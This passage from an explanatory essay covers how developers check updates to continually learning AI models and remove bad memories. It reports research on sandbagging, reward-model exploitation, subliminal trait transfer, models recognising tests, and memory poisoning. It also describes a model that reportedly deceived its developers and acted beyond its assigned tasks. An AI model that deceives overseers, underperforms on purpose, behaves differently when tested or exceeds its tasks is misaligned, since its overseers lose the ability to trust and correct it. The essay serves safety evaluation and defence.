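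Their adapter also gave false alarms and missed important things. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of answers from two models that did underperform, but also in 15.8 per cent of answers from models with other faults. For a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, it revealed 16 of 52 learned habits but never the aim behind them. It was also worse at reporting behaviours that the model already had when the adapter was trained. Correct reports fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one such behaviour and from 26 to 10 per cent for another. A fault missed in one update may therefore be harder to find later.

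In most of these tests, researchers had planted the behaviours, whereas a developer who updates a model usually worries about side effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 213 models that other people had trained for their own purposes. They gave each model and its original version 1,523 harmful requests and measured whether training had made the model more or less likely to comply. They then trained adapters to describe these shifts. The adapters worked to some extent on models and types of harm absent from their training data. The adapters did better when they could process the original model's activations separately from the change, which is easy when the change is itself an adapter.

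The model's descriptions are useful for deciding what to test next, but they are too unreliable for a reviewer to approve an update just because they contain no sign of a problem.

### Testing the old and new versions side by side

The most direct check is to give the old and new versions the same tasks. Suppose a tester uses 500 tasks. Both versions succeed on 470 and both fail on ten. Only the old version succeeds on 15, and only the new one succeeds on five. The old version's success rate is 97 per cent, and the new one's is 95 per cent.

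If the two versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to succeed on each of the 20 tasks where their results differ. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then happen about 4 per cent of the time. If the tester had given each version a different set of 500 tasks and found the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap about 11 per cent of the time. Pairing the tests therefore makes a decline easier to detect, and it also gives the tester 15 specific failures to read.

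Serious failures may be too rare to appear at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of almost 1 per cent is still possible at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a month would get about 100 of them wrong. The upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. This limit holds only if the trials resemble real use and are independent, which 300 rewordings of one request would not be.

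Choosing what to test is also hard, because training on a narrow subject can change behaviour elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and Yoshida and colleagues cite other work in which such data made models more sycophantic or less willing to admit what they did not know. If an update comes from coding sessions, testers should therefore also check how the model handles medical questions and requests for help with crimes.

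An overall score can hide this problem. Kowal and colleagues found that a model trained on their full set of code examples had an "evil" rating of about 1 out of 100, but the rating was about ten times as high when they trained it on only the most influential examples.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chooses cats. Misaligned behaviour can also pass between models in this way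 (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026), and reading the training data would not reveal it.

Studies disagree on whether the effect depends on low-rank adapters. Nief and colleagues argue that it does, and that it disappears when training can change all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with low-rank training, and explains it as the student learning a direction that shifts its activations much as a persona vector does. If so, this is a drawback of adapters, which are otherwise easier to control. But avoiding adapters does not remove the risk, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model when training could change every weight.

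Tang and colleagues also found that the effect is strongest between closely related models. When the teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did, and their typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different designs, Pythia and OLMo, only 14 per cent of students exceeded every control, and their typical increase was 2.5 points.

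Their other experiments are closer to a sleep phase. The student learned by distillation on ordinary text that it had written itself. It picked up the teacher's preference for an animal although the researchers had screened the text for references to that animal. Excluding animal names from the comparison of probabilities greatly reduced the effect, but some of it remained when teacher and student started as the same model. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

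Behrouz and colleagues use the same basic kind of training for consolidation, with a teacher and student that are almost the same model. Consolidation could therefore copy an unwanted trait from a fast block into a slower one, even if all the practice text looks harmless. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Behrouz and colleagues do not report a test for it.

Such a trait can also be invisible in ordinary tests. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions that called for an animal, and the tenth did so in 21 per cent. Without the standard instructions that open each conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but on every question their activations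 were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting models for being likely to pass on enough data.

Nief and colleagues found an even larger difference. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During training, the student's opening instructions called it ChatGPT. It then chose wolves 97.9 per cent of the time when given the same instructions, but 0.9 per cent of the time when the instructions called it Qwen. Testers should therefore use the exact instructions the model will have in practice, as well as several others.

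Model diffing may help here because it doesn't depend on the tester asking the right question. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes included a model that had acquired a trait through subliminal learning. Prevention is less advanced. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* discusses averaging the weight changes from several tasks, so that the parts specific to each task cancel out and a shared hidden trait remains. But the trait may be so small that the average mostly reflects useful skills. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) says comparatively little is known about preventing subliminal learning.

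### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found that, in some tests, the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so.

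The researchers found this by translating activations into text. One model describes the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

Testers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for this purpose. If a model behaves worse after such steering, its good behaviour may have depended on that awareness, although the steering could also have disturbed something else.

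These tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in writing. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A worrying result would be a good reason to delay an update and investigate, but approving an update would require more evidence than a reassuring result from these tools.

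### A check that stopped a release

Behavioural tests can stop the release of even a major product. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

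OpenAI refused the update even though it had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. The case shows that a company can reject a candidate update after finding a problem, but it gives little evidence of how many problems such tests miss. A team of researchers also could not examine each update to a system that consolidates every night.

The decision also applied to the whole model, so OpenAI withheld the improvements along with the faults. A system that trained a separate adapter on each batch of experience could reject one batch and keep the rest, if the adapters did not depend on one another. Testers would still have to check the accepted adapters together, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination.

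## What would a checkpoint miss, and can a bad memory be removed later?

A checkpoint covers only the changes that pass through it. An agent may act on new information before the check, or learn continuously without pausing for one. It may also store conclusions from a note that someone later withdraws. Small losses can also pass the check one at a time. Some bad memories will therefore reach the lasting store, and the damage they do depends partly on how well people can remove them.

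### Acting before the check

The agent that received the fraudulent email about a supplier's bank account could pay before anyone reviewed its notes. Developers can address this by adding a checkpoint before irreversible actions.

In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a checkpoint on the database principle that writing something down is different from committing to it. Each new note starts as tentative. Software then checks that the evidence is strong enough, that the note is still in date, that it doesn't conflict with a better-supported note, and that nobody is withdrawing a note it derives from. While a note is tentative, the software blocks irreversible actions. For example, an agent that notes that an order qualifies for a refund must settle that note before it can pay the refund.

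In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harm with any of five language models. On three of the models, it used up to 14 per cent more tokens than the other methods. A stricter setting also required the store to hold at least one fully checked note. This had little downside once the store had such notes, but with a new store, applying it to every task lowered success on the harder tests by up to 30 percentage points.

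The gate checks the state of the notes but not where a payment's details came from, so it can miss an account number that goes straight from an email into a payment without becoming a note. The gate should therefore also check the payment details themselves, as Louck's rule for untrusted account numbers does. This would delay only some payments. If an agent makes 500 payments a day and ten use bank details that have changed since the last review, only those ten have to wait.

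### Learning without a pause

When a system's weights change continually, each change takes effect before anyone can examine it. Developers can prevent this by running two copies, one that serves users with frozen weights and one that learns. Testers periodically examine a snapshot of the learning copy, and if the snapshot passes, it replaces the frozen copy.

This takes more computing power, and users get older knowledge. With one snapshot a day and six hours of testing, a new fact takes 6 to 30 hours to reach them, 18 on average. The agent could rely on notes in the meantime, but its actions would then need the gate again.

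The arrangement doesn't suit fast weights that change within a session, because the model needs them to follow the text. Clearing them after each session limits how long a mistake lasts, but it also discards what the model learned in that session.

### Conclusions that outlive their source

In a brain, recalling a memory can make it changeable again. Software can read a note without altering it, but agents often write down what they conclude from a note, and those conclusions can remain after the note is deleted.

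In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested how five memory products handle outdated rules. Some products mark an old rule as revoked but keep it so people can consult the history. Each of nine scenarios paired an old rule that allowed a risky action, such as sending personal data to outside companies, with a new rule that forbade it. Nine language models then chose what to do, ten times per scenario.

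Two of the products, one with its default filter switched off, returned the revoked rule every time and ranked it above its replacement. The agents received the text of both rules without the mark, so they couldn't tell which was current, and they followed the revoked one in 43.1 per cent of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 per cent. Withholding marked rules whenever an agent read its memory reduced it to zero.

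This filter works only on memories marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied the rule change as ordinary text, three of the five products never marked the old rule as revoked. The filter also failed after an agent had followed the old rule and the researchers had stored its decision as a new note. The new note carried no mark, so later agents took the forbidden action in 72 to 83 per cent of runs. When one product's ordinary process chose what to store, it kept only 12 per cent of such decisions, and later agents took the forbidden action in 8 to 13 per cent of runs.

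A reviewing agent that used the same memory store helped little. Without the filter, it chose the forbidden action in 96 per cent of the runs where the first agent had.

To restore a boundary, developers can treat every conclusion as a new candidate update and link it to all the notes the agent had read. Withdrawing a note would also withdraw the conclusions that followed from it. But the agent would have to wait for a check before building on its own work, and removing one note could remove many others.

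### How small losses add up

If each update reduces one of a model's abilities by 1 per cent, the model retains about 74 per cent of that ability after 30 updates (0.99³⁰), even though no single update does much harm.

Testers who compare each version only with the previous one could easily approve all 30. If the original model solves 480 of 500 test tasks, the first update reduces this to about 475. The old version might solve ten tasks that the new one fails, while the new one solves five that the old one fails. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time, so the testers have little reason to object. But after 30 updates the model solves only about 355 tasks, and a comparison with the original makes the loss obvious. A rule that no version may fall more than 5 per cent below the original would stop the series at the sixth update.

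Real losses would be less regular, and some updates would be improvements. Testers still need the previous version to help them find which update caused a sudden fault.

The fixed reference should be a set of tasks with known right answers, not the original model's outputs, because a model that learns should change some of its answers. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models to stay close to their earlier outputs even after an update. These models later learned to classify news with 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.0 per cent for models without this training. When the comparison model had received the same update, accuracy was 85.2 per cent. The study used a training penalty rather than a test, but a test that marked down every changed answer would probably discourage learning too.

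Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a useless update will pass by luck. If each useless update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 30 passes is 79 per cent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes a statistical method that limits the risk of accepting a useless update. Stricter limits generally require more evidence, so good updates would also take longer to approve.

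### Five ways to remove a memory

The options for removing a bad memory differ mainly in how much else they remove and how much of the memory they leave behind.

| Method | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an old store | Every change since the copy | Good notes made since then go too |
| Delete one entry | That entry | Summaries and conclusions based on it remain |
| Delete everything derived from it | The entry and its recorded descendants | Much harmless material may go too |
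| Detach an adapter | Everything the adapter learned | Its useful lessons go too |
| Unlearn from the base weights | The model's tendency to state the knowledge | Later training may bring it back |

Restoring an old store is simple in principle, but Ding and colleagues found a way to roll back in only 27 of the 435 works. A restored agent may also repeat a payment. It words the new request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as a separate payment. To prevent this, the system needs a log of irreversible actions that survives the restoration, so the agent can reuse the logged result instead of acting again.

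*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes stores that keep every version of a note and label one as active. People can then restore an earlier version of one note without changing the others. This works for correcting an error but not for erasing a secret, because the old text is still in the store.

Agents are not very good at removing bad entries themselves while keeping the good ones. In *MEMSECBENCH*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed harmful instructions from when they were written to memory through to repair. They tested 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the instruction persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases and went on to cause the intended harm in 50.3 per cent. The researchers also asked each agent to repair its memory, without telling it which entry was bad. Where the instruction had persisted,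 agents removed or neutralised it 86.3 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 56.1 per cent for repairs that also kept every good memory the agent was supposed to keep.

This rate of clean repair ranged from 21 to 93 per cent across the combinations. With the same memory system and the same model, it was 93 per cent under one agent program and 24 per cent under another. A company therefore has to test its own combination. Small differences mean little, because each case ran only once per combination and a language model judged most of the results. That judge agreed with human annotators about 91 per cent of the time.

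A person who knows which entry is wrong can delete it directly, but its content may survive elsewhere. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted messages containing a secret but left the summaries made from them. A single question then recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never from agents that had not received it. When they removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. The benchmark had a complete record of which summaries used which messages, but a working system may not have one.

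A fact can also follow from notes that never state it. In an example from *MemCut* (2026), a user wants an assistant to forget that the user's company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The fact depends on four links, such as the hiring and the ownership, and two messages support each link. The assistant can work out the fact until both messages for at least one link are deleted, so deleting one message from each of two links achieves nothing.

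*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes a way to delete everything derived from a message without having to find each derived memory. The system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying a message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups. In a test, an attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, and none with this system.

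The drawback is that harmless memories become unreadable too. If a memory draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, it survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

When p is 1 per cent, a memory based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and one based on 130 has a 27 per cent chance. In the experiment, deleting 1 per cent of messages erased 3.8 per cent of memories written from four messages at a time and 73 per cent of those written from whole sessions. The smaller groups also led to better answers. The model can rewrite lost memories from the surviving messages, with another call for each affected session or group.

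*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws all the descendants of a bad memory, then restores those it can rebuild and check. In one set of tests, it restored 33.1 per cent of them after a correction but only 5.1 per cent after a deletion, because most could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

This kind of deletion can't remove a copy if nobody recorded where it came from. In some of the MemTX tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring the source. Every method failed in all of these cases.

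### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Detaching an adapter doesn't undo any later training on text the adapter helped to produce. If the bad knowledge is in the base weights, developers can go back to an earlier snapshot and repeat the later training without the bad material. This is thorough but takes a lot of compute. Machine unlearning takes less, because it changes the existing model so that it loses selected knowledge and keeps the rest.

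The main question is whether removed knowledge returns when the model trains again. *Not All Change Is Damage* tested this with facts about real people that a 3-billion-weight Llama model had learned in its original training. The removal methods were gradient difference, which trains the model to get the unwanted facts wrong while preserving others; RMU, which disrupts the activations that the facts produce; and NPO, which teaches the model to avoid its old answers. The paper also tested each method with an added rehearsal stage, which trains the model to keep the facts suppressed even after simulated attempts to relearn them.

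| Method | Unwanted facts, after unlearning | After training on a tenth of them | After unrelated training | Facts to keep, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 48.1% | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| Gradient difference with rehearsal | 0% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 88.0% |
| RMU | 0% | 52.6% | 14.3% | 77.8% |
| RMU with rehearsal | 0% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 56.3% |
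| NPO with rehearsal | 0% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 61.4% |

The figures are the percentages of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Before unlearning, it got 91.9 per cent right on the unwanted facts and 89.2 per cent on the facts to keep. The figures after further training are the highest from several training settings, and the third column covers only unwanted facts that were not in the new training material. A model that had lost the facts would sometimes guess correctly, so a score of zero suggests the model was avoiding the right answers. NPO limited relearning well, but it also badly damaged other knowledge.

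In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned models with a control that had never trained on the unwanted material. They measured how easily the start of an answer led a model to reproduce the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. After further training on only the material to be kept, the score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 0.11 to 0.41, while the control's stayed at 0.06. So the rise came from something the unlearned model had retained. Removing the weights that mattered most for the unwanted material worked better. The score rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, but the model scored 0.38 for general usefulness, compared with 0.60 for the control.

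The form of new training material can matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), questions with the same structure but about different people restored forgotten information, while differently structured material about the same people did not. An agent that processes similar invoices every day might therefore bring back an old account number, although nobody has tested that case.

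Unlearning methods are improving. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a model treated with one version of NPO stayed close to a model that had never trained on the unwanted data, even after relearning on a tenth of that data. But these experiments used fairly small models and brief further training, so they are weak evidence that removal would last through hundreds of nightly updates.

As with the forgotten memories that light revived in mice, a failure to respond doesn't prove that the trace is gone. But the mechanisms differ, because light makes the labelled neurons fire directly, whereas relearning changes the model's weights again. The mice had also forgotten naturally, while the developers had trained the model to suppress its answers.

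Developers who control a model can repeat the removal. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of a model's removed knowledge of hazardous biology, but reapplying the original unlearning change reduced it again with little compute. A system that learns every night could reapply the change after each update. Its fixed reference tests should include questions about the removed knowledge, so testers notice if it returns.
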